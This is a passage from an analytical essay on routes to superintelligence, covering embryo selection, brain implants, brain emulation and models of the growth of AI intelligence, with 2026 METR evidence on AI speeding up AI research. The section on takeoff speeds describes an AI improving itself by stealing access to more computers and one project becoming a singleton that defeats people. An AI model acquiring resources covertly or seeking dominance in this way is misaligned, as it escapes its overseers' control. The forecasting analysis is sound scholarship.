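### Trade-offs between traits

Enhancing one trait can worsen another, as with the mice that learned faster but felt more pain. According to a calculation in the essay on *Science fictions*, choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. Genes associated with higher IQ also overlap somewhat with those associated with autism and with lower conscientiousness.

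Some of these links may reflect family circumstances rather than biology. When researchers compared siblings, several apparent genetic links between education and health shrank towards zero. Parents could also select on a combined score that weighs disease risk against intelligence, though the gain in intelligence would be smaller. But this would only limit side effects on the traits included in the score, so others could accumulate over many rounds of selection, as Nourbakhsh warned they would with self-editing.

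In British data, the variants' direct effects on a person's cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects on that ability linked to the same variants in the person's parents. Taken literally, this means people selected for intelligence might provide a slightly worse environment for their children's intelligence, which would undo some of the gain. According to the essay, it is more likely that such studies contain an unidentified bias. Either way, it is risky to simply add up gains over generations.

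### What the law allows

In the United States, parents can legally choose embryos for predicted intelligence, so the accuracy of those predictions limits progress more than the law does. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, points out that testing now reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line between information and selection.

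The rules on editing embryos for a pregnancy are much stricter. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Since 2015 the US Congress has used spending laws to stop regulators from considering a trial. British law allows doctors to start a pregnancy only with eggs and sperm that came from ovaries and testes, so it also rules out iterated embryo selection. Some of these countries still allow scientists to edit embryos for research.

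Laws can change, but slowly. In 2015 Britain permitted mitochondrial donation, which replaces the faulty energy-producing parts of an egg or embryo with a donor's to prevent inherited disease. Ten years later, doctors published their first results, which covered eight births. Enhancement would probably take longer to win approval, because a healthy embryo has no disease to weigh against the risks. Many countries already allow gene editing as a treatment for adults, so the bigger obstacle to enhancing adults is the lack of a method that works.

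### Whether better AI would make biology fast

Pearce replies that AI will shorten every step. He writes, "The smarter our AI, the greater our opportunities for reciprocal improvement", and he expects quantum computers to test large numbers of genetic changes before anyone tries them. He concludes that biological humanity will be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion.

AI can speed up research much more than it can speed up growth. Suppose a round of enhancement takes *R* years of research and *W* years of waiting for bodies to develop and trials to finish. If AI speeds up research by a factor of *a*, the round takes *R*/*a* + *W* years. With ten years of research and 25 of waiting, a tenfold increase in research speed shortens the round from 35 years to 26, and no amount of AI could bring it below 25. For adult editing, with perhaps four years of research and two of trials, the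 same increase would shorten a round from six years to 2.4.

Better algorithms may not improve the scores much either. In studies of blood-cell traits, neural networks predicted no better than simpler methods, because most of the genetic effects just add together. Larger and better data would help more, but AI cannot quickly produce records of how millions of people's lives turned out. AI could do more for gene editing, by identifying causal variants and designing safer ways to deliver the editing tools.

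In Pearce's loop, biological enhancement currently depends on AI for speed far more than AI depends on biological enhancement. AI would keep improving if nobody enhanced human beings, as it has since 2012 with unenhanced engineers, whereas genetic enhancement would continue more slowly if AI stopped improving. The balance could change if enhanced people arrived in time to improve AI faster than it could improve itself.

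Pearce could answer that a driver also chooses the direction. As long as AI remains a tool, people decide what it is for, even if machines set the pace, and wiser people might decide better. They would lose that control if AI began to pursue goals of its own. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce concedes that if a machine intelligence explosion is as close as some people think, there will probably be too little time to reset human happiness genetically. On the same timetable, there would be too little time to raise human intelligence very far.

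## Can brains be linked to computers or copied into them?

Kurzweil's merger would add machinery to the brains people already have, so it would not have to wait for children to grow up. It depends on brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between living neurons and a computer, and on whole brain emulation, which would run a working copy of a brain on a computer. Interfaces already help some paralysed people talk, but nobody has produced a validated emulation of even a worm's brain.

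### How an interface reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief pulse of voltage, or spike, which a fine electrode can detect from about a tenth of a millimetre away. An implant counts the spikes at each electrode and sends the counts to a computer. The user attempts particular movements or sentences while a program learns which patterns of firing go with them. The program can then estimate from new firing what the user is trying to do. In speech implants, it identifies intended sounds and assembles them into likely words. Most of these implants' electrodes are in areas that control the mouth and throat, so they decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts in general.

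Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and has flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. The first version had 1,024 electrodes. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had received a device by November 2026. American regulators had just let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device.

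The best evidence that an implant can work in daily life comes from Casey Harrell, who lost his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave him an implant with 256 electrodes. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell used it without researchers present to produce about 2 million words, at 56 words a minute. The 99 percent accuracy comes from controlled tests. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) adds that such systems still need a lot of equipment and specialist support.

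Mandarin is harder to decode because a syllable's pitch can change its meaning. A team in Shanghai gave a woman with ALS a second implant to read the signals for pitch, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). After more than a month of training, the system decoded about 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud and 110 when she spoke silently. Paradromics, an American company, announced in September 2026 that the first user of its implant had talked to her grandchildren by phone.

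### What implants can write into a brain

An implant writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Each pulse affects many neurons at once, so the method is much less precise than the brain's own signalling.

More than a million people have cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes. Paralysed volunteers have felt touches on their fingers when researchers stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch. In 2021 researchers in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could see spots of light and recognise some letters. Neuralink has put a visual implant in a blind cat, but its *Clinical Trials* still lists the implant as "upcoming" in people.

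These devices write sensations. The closest researchers have come to writing a memory was in a 2018 experiment on epilepsy patients. They recorded patterns of firing in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and later stimulated it with similar patterns. The patients' recall improved by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories they were already forming but did not give them any new knowledge.

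Skills would be particularly hard to write into a brain. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist to another, which would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge.

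### From a thousand electrodes to the cloud

Kurzweil predicts that nanobots the size of blood cells will link the neocortex to the cloud. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Because Kurzweil would attach the cloud to the top of the cortical hierarchy, the link might need to reach only a fraction of them. If that fraction were 1 percent, the link would have to reach 160 million neurons. That is about 160,000 times as many as a thousand electrodes could record at one neuron each, or a little over 17 doublings.

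*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the effective data rate of neural recording has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, 17 doublings would take until about 2070. This projection is optimistic, because the estimate includes optical methods that researchers use in animals and covers only reading from the brain.

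The nanobots do not exist. In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Koene described a plan at Harvard for recording devices the size of a red blood cell, about 8 micrometres across, which would use infrared light for power and communication. In 2025 researchers at Cornell University reported recording from mice for a year with a wireless implant powered by light, but it was about 300 micrometres long. A nanobot would also have to reach the right neurons without blocking blood vessels, and stimulate those neurons as well as record from them.

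Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to solve these engineering problems. It might, but surgeons would still have to spend years testing the devices in people. Researchers gave a paralysed man an early implant of this kind in 2004, and 22 years later the technology was only entering its first pivotal trial in the United States. A working cloud link by 2030 therefore looks very unlikely, and one in the later 2030s would require AI to speed up progress enormously.

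### Ten bits a second

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom questions whether a faster connection would help healthy people. He points out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits of data a second, and the visual cortex is well adapted to interpreting it. A screen can therefore deliver information much faster than a person can use it.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people use only about 10 bits a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits can pick out one option from 1,024. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

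The limit holds even when people only memorise, so slow fingers do not explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. Zheng and Meister count about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards manages about 18. Yet the light-sensitive cells of the eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, about a hundred million times as much as a person uses.

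If a word has five characters and each carries one bit, speech implants already come fairly close to the rates of ordinary communication:

| Method | Output per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting | 90 characters | 1.5 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 words | 4.7 |
| Speech implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 words | 5.2 |
| Faster speech implant | 78 words | 6.5 |
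| Expert typing | 120 words | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 words | 13 |

Musk argues that people need Neuralink because they have a "bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". A person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though they could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead of Neuralink.

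The figure depends on the task and how the bits are counted. Zheng and Meister's table gives 30 to 50 bits a second for recognising objects. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit for perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits a second, although he runs Paradromics and has a commercial interest in faster interfaces. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information*, 2025).

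Kurzweil's best reply is that 10 bits a second measures a whole person's behaviour, while the parts of a brain exchange far more. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, so at that rate they could carry about 2 billion bits a second. The halves would work together much less well if they had to communicate by telephone. If the cloud became part of a person's thinking, as each half of the brain is now, the speed of speech would not limit the connection. Jiang also accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings than behaviour reveals, though nobody has measured one.

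The reply supports the possibility of a merger, but Kurzweil would still have to show that an adult brain could learn to work with artificial layers as closely as the two halves of a brain do, which grow together from before birth. People also seem to think about only one thing at a time, despite having billions of neurons. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, and neuroscientists do not know why. If extra layers did not change this, the cloud would work outside the person's awareness and supply its answers as hunches. These could be extremely useful, but a phone could deliver many of the same answers a second or two later.

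Reading more of the brain creates another problem, because the brain contains words a person has considered and rejected as well as words they want to say. Jiang argues that users must select and confirm what counts as their own expression. Prediction can reduce the number of choices, but a system that waits for users' approval cannot run much faster than they can decide.

### How to copy a brain

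Emulation would avoid having to connect a living brain to a machine, because the whole mind would already be software. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have to produce the same behaviour as the person through the same internal causes, so it could retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

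The work has five steps:

1. Researchers record activity in the living brain to learn how its neurons respond.
2. After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses where neurons connect, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
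4. Researchers choose equations for the cells and adjust them to fit the recordings.
5. They run the model with a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Models of neurons range from very simple to very detailed. A common simple one treats a neuron as a leaky container of charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI.

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the incoming current, R the resistance and τ the time the charge takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Firing slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the connected neurons, which the wiring diagram identifies. More detailed models also calculate how charged particles cross the cell membrane.

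Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded every spike from at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. A short recording could also miss abilities the brain rarely uses, and Koene notes that stimulating the brain to bring them out would change its connections. The scan destroys the brain, so it cannot provide the gradual replacement on which Kurzweil bases his case for personal survival.

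### Flies, mice and people

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and 523 million synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections.

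Models built from some of these maps already produce recognisable behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, and his colleagues modelled the fly brain using its wiring and simple leaky neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. Other researchers have connected models of the worm's nervous system to simulated bodies that reproduce some of its movements. But the fly model did not learn from experience, and a short feeding response is a small part of what a fly does.

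Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. These rough figures cover only the mapping, and they are probably too low for current methods because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated.

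The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since the worm map. At that rate, a human map would cost more than $1 billion until the 2090s. AI could bring that date forward considerably, since checking the tracing by hand is one of the main bottlenecks and software already does much of the work. Storage is also a problem. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced about 1,600 terabytes of data, and a human brain at the same resolution would produce about 2 billion terabytes. By contrast, Zheng and Meister estimate that the strengths of all its synapses would fit into about 50 terabytes, not counting the data on which neurons they connect.

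Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers first collect complete data on worms, young zebrafish and flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs. Meanwhile, others would develop cheaper ways to map mammal brains, as well as computers with enough memory and fast enough connections between chips. Zanichelli's team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so more money and staff could speed up the work.

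### Bray and Koene on what a copy must include

Dennis Bray, a biologist at the University of Cambridge, and Koene disagreed in the 2012 volume about which details matter. Bray was responding to a claim that scientists would soon "reverse engineer" the brain. He described a young man with ALS who had asked the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski why the disease remained incurable if researchers understood neurons so well.

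Bray argued that a model of neurons and synapses leaves out too much. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein and changes shape as an animal learns. Hormones, blood flow and supporting cells also affect the brain, and each brain develops through years of contact with the world. Bray judged an IBM simulation with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, about the size of a cat's brain, "less effective than an electric kettle". It produced waves of activity but could not smell food or tell day from night.

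Koene replied that Bray had confused copying a brain with understanding or repairing one. People replace faulty computer chips far more often than they fix them, and a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its user can't read. In Koene's view, an emulation only has to reproduce how each neuron turns inputs into outputs. If a molecule switches a neuron between two modes, the program might need just one extra bit to record the neuron's current mode, rather than a model of the molecule.

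Koene's distinction answers the point about ALS. The IBM example does not count against emulation, because its programmers had not copied the wiring of any particular cat. The fly model also supports Koene, since it made good predictions using very simple neurons with the right connections. But his method works only if researchers know which inputs and modes matter over a lifetime of learning. Zanichelli and colleagues called this a central unresolved question in 2025, and most models still leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Bray's doubts are therefore strongest about emulating a person who can keep learning.

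Bray did not think any of this would hold back AI. He wrote that machines could match human performance at any intellectual task within about a decade, by methods that had little to do with the brain.

### An upload as descendant, software and workforce

A successful emulation would combine features of all three accounts. It would begin with a human's memories and character, as Kurzweil and Pearce want humanity's successors to do. It would run on computers, so Pearce would deny that it was conscious. Its owner could copy it, speed it up or edit it, as with the software MIRI fears.

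Calling an upload a human descendant is still ambiguous. In the same 2012 volume, the philosopher David Roden uses "wide descent" to cover any being that results from human technical activity, including uploads, synthetic life and AI. By that definition, even a machine that destroyed humanity could be a human descendant. Pearce's question of whether humanity's successors will be its descendants therefore needs a narrower definition of "descendant", such as a being that inherits a human mind or human genes.

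An emulation would also overcome the ten-bit limit, while an implant might not. If a person handles 10 bits a second, a copy running a thousand times faster would handle 10,000 bits per second of outside time, even if it had only one thought at a time. Engineers could add memory or connect other programs without surgery, which makes emulation a better route than implants to the enormous gains Kurzweil expects.

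Robin Hanson has worked out what might happen if emulation arrived before human-level AI, first in a 1994 essay and then in *The Age of Em* (2016). Companies would make many copies of the most productive workers, and Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people. If running a copy of a lawyer cost $2 an hour, competing firms would keep adding copies until lawyers' wages fell close to $2. He expects the economy to double about every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living and would have to depend on investments or charity.

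Hanson's forecast requires emulation to come first, and by late 2026 AI was far ahead. But much of his economic argument applies to any worker that employers can copy cheaply, including an AI that wasn't copied from a human brain. His scenario also shows that people could lose their economic power to minds with human values, even if no one builds the alien intelligence MIRI describes.

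## Steady exponential growth or a sudden explosion?

Kurzweil and MIRI both expect machine intelligence to surpass anything biology can produce. Kurzweil expects it to keep doubling at a fairly regular pace, whereas Yudkowsky expects the doublings to come faster and faster once machines do the research. The shape of the growth affects how much warning people would get and whether one machine could get far ahead of all the others.

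### What the exponent does

An equation like the one Sandberg used for technology can express the disagreement. Let I be intelligence, measured by something like the ability to do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = cI^k,

where c is a constant and k measures how strongly each gain speeds up the next. On this equation, every doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. When k is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, so growth is slower than exponential. When k is 1, they all take the same time, which is the exponential growth Kurzweil expects. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last.

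Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If every later one does too, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take ten years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fits within 12/(1 − ½) = 24 months. After 22½ months the gain would be only sixteenfold, but it would reach a thousandfold about six weeks later.

In *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky used a version of this example in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. He assumed that each doubling needs a fixed amount of thinking, which machines running twice as fast would finish in half the time. The assumption leaves out work that doesn't speed up with thought, such as building a chip factory.

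Any k above 1 implies infinite intelligence in a finite time, so such growth, like that in Sandberg's equation, can last only for a while. It can also be hard to tell which curve the world is on. If k is 1.1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take seven and a half years instead of ten years, and the first few would look much like those on Kurzweil's curve.

### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

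In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942.

A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Let m be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to (Yudkowsky writes k, but it is not the exponent above). If m is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor m was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The growth was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same m on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.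 Fermi could work this out beforehand because he understood uranium, but nobody understands minds well enough to do the same calculation for an AI.

A constant m above 1 gives exponential growth, at a speed that depends on how long each cycle takes. Growth becomes faster than exponential if m rises or the cycles get shorter. Better algorithms might raise m, and faster processors might shorten the cycles.

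Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that does a million units of work might gain log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units, and adding those 6 to the million would yield almost nothing more. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", a single AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers.

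He argues for an explosion partly from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*, so the returns on improving brains did not fall sharply over that range. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

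The evolutionary record is some evidence against a fizzle, but it is weak evidence about the returns to AI research. Engineers have so far kept AI progress going by using vastly more chips every few years. Events have also only partly matched Yudkowsky's illustrative story, in which an AI becomes clever enough to predict protein structures, then orders custom proteins by email and builds molecular factories with them. AlphaFold has since largely solved structure prediction, but it is a specialised program and no takeoff followed.

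### Hanson's many contributors

Separate tools that each do one thing well are closer to what Robin Hanson expected. He and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson thought that useful intelligence consists mostly of many specialised skills and pieces of knowledge. He also argued that innovations are usually small and come from many places, and that competitors copy or buy them. Farming and industry each made the economy grow far faster, but neither let one small group take over the world. He therefore expected AI to speed up growth enormously without any single project getting far ahead.

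Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter more than a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence. He also doubted that rival AI projects could exchange improvements easily, since a part designed for one mind might not work in another.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky attributes the "combustion" view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On that view, no single AI could contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, because it would be competing with an economy of seven billion people. World output would eventually double every one to twelve months, which would be startling but would give people some chance to react.

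Modern AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. General learning methods have beaten systems built on hand-written knowledge, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on general insights would suggest. But those methods took years of gradual improvement and huge numbers of chips, and several companies use much the same ones, as Hanson would have predicted.

The exponent k also affects how much a head start matters. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, but one starts six months earlier. If every doubling takes 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, the leader's capability grows without limit as month 24 approaches, while the follower, 18 months into its own growth, has doubled only twice, to four times its starting capability. A small lead could therefore turn the leader into a singleton, but only if it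 keeps its methods secret, because a follower that copied them would catch up.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

If AI's self-improvement loop needed new hardware, it would be harder to do without Hanson's many contributors. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides AI's self-improvement into three loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make more chips.

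The loops take different amounts of time. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though developers can improve an existing one faster. Better chip designs have to go into production, and making as many new chips as already exist might take about a year. Building a new factory takes years. These delays limit how sudden an explosion can be. If no doubling could take less than three months, the series of 12, 6 and 3 months would stop shortening at the third doubling, and ten doublings would take three and a half years instead of two.

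Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. Suppose that software quality, A, is proportional to S^r, where S is all the research done so far. If AIs do all the research, S grows in proportion to A, and then

dA/dt ∝ A^(2 − 1/r).

So k is 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 exactly when r is. The best estimate of r that Davidson and colleagues cite for software is 1.2, which makes k about 1.17. If the first doubling took 12 months, ten doublings would take a little over six years, which is faster than exponential growth but much longer than 24 months. Full automation might make the first doubling much shorter than 12 months, which would shorten the whole series. The estimate of r is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so k could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.7. The evidence does not rule out either a fizzle or an explosion.

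Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. The chance rises to 75 percent if chip design is included and 90 percent if chip production is too, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. They think better software could raise effective computing power about ten-trillionfold before it reached physical limits. Judging by recent experience, that would equal four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

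Each loop would also spread power differently. An explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever owned the best algorithms and the most chips, probably in the United States. If it needed better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power. If it needed many new factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, could play a much larger part. A single dominant machine is therefore most likely if better software is enough to cause an explosion.

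### Thorstad's burden of proof

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that believers in an explosion have not justified their strong assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for the explosion they expect. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Most models of an explosion therefore use faster growth. In one from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold before 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

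Rapid growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and when that day passed, a little over eight billion people were alive. Thorstad argues that defenders of an explosion must show that growth would stay fast through many orders of magnitude. Modis made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's curves.

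Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law held only because companies spent far more on that research.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. Because research productivity fell eighteenfold, companies needed eighteen times the effort to keep up the same pace, which is a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. So each doubling of effort still went with about five doublings of the transistor count, roughly the figure Davidson and colleagues use for chip technology. Ideas can become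 harder to find without stopping the loop if the loop supplies enough extra effort. But the effort in chip research included money, equipment and experiments, which an AI could not supply just by thinking faster.

Thorstad argues that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect an explosion, though he does not claim that one is impossible. His argument works well against confident forecasts. It is less reassuring about MIRI's warning, since a machine might not need to be a thousand times as intelligent as people to defeat them.

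### More's brakes

Max More, who predicted a "surge" in 1998, argues in two 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*, that economic, social and psychological obstacles would slow the effects of even human-level AI. Companies have to reorganise before they can use a new technology well, and people may not want to change how they live. American factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around steam engines.

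These brakes act mainly on the economy outside AI companies. An AI laboratory can adopt its own product as soon as it is ready, and its staff want to use it. So the software loop could run quickly inside one company while hospitals and schools were still deciding whether to buy an older model. The brakes would matter much more to a loop that needed new factories, which require land, permits and electricity.

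Slow institutions can also make a fast change more dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, warns that people would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds much faster than human institutions were designed to work. A government that takes five years to pass a law can do little to protect people from an explosion that takes two. Slow institutions are therefore a better reason to expect daily life to change gradually, as Kurzweil does, than to expect people to keep control.

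### What AI's progress in 2026 shows

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests the shape of the growth by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite, to four measures of AI's abilities. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines fitted those three best, and the line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was two to three times as steep as the other.

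One of these measures is the length of task, in the time people need for it, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth. Two straight lines therefore suggest a single switch to faster exponential growth, with k still at 1. But several curves that keep accelerating fitted almost as well, so the data do not determine k. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and the other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

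Computing power has grown less explosively. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. This growth fits Kurzweil's exponential curve and shows no sign yet of a runaway loop in chip production.

The best evidence about the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's index of AI benchmarks were rising 1.9 times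 as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports.

AI is now helping to build better AI, which is the beginning of Good's loop, although people still direct the work. This does not prove that k is above 1, because a single doubling of the pace could come from a rise in c, after which growth would continue at a faster exponential rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, but that unreleased models make continuing acceleration more likely. Outsiders cannot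 fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both software and chips, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, or three times as fast if each contributed half of the earlier growth. Research also depends on labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

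On this calculation, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", though he now considers it more likely. He thinks AI's contribution to research has grown faster than he expected, and that the evidence counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without more computing power. But a shortage of computing power for experiments might still cap progress at several times today's pace.

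The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this by November had been less than 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

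Some of these dates do not depend on an explosion. One of the group's simplest methods extends the recent pace without further acceleration and still reaches a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. Faster-than-exponential growth matters more for what happens afterwards. The forecasts rely heavily on METR's report, so they are not independent evidence for it.

A mix of steady trends can easily look like an explosion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a steady three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth sped up even though neither company's growth did. If both companies keep growing at these rates,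 combined growth will approach tenfold a year but not exceed it.

### Judgement and the speed of institutions

The 2026 figures mostly concern tasks whose answers a computer can check. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that abilities on checkable tasks were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's employees found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

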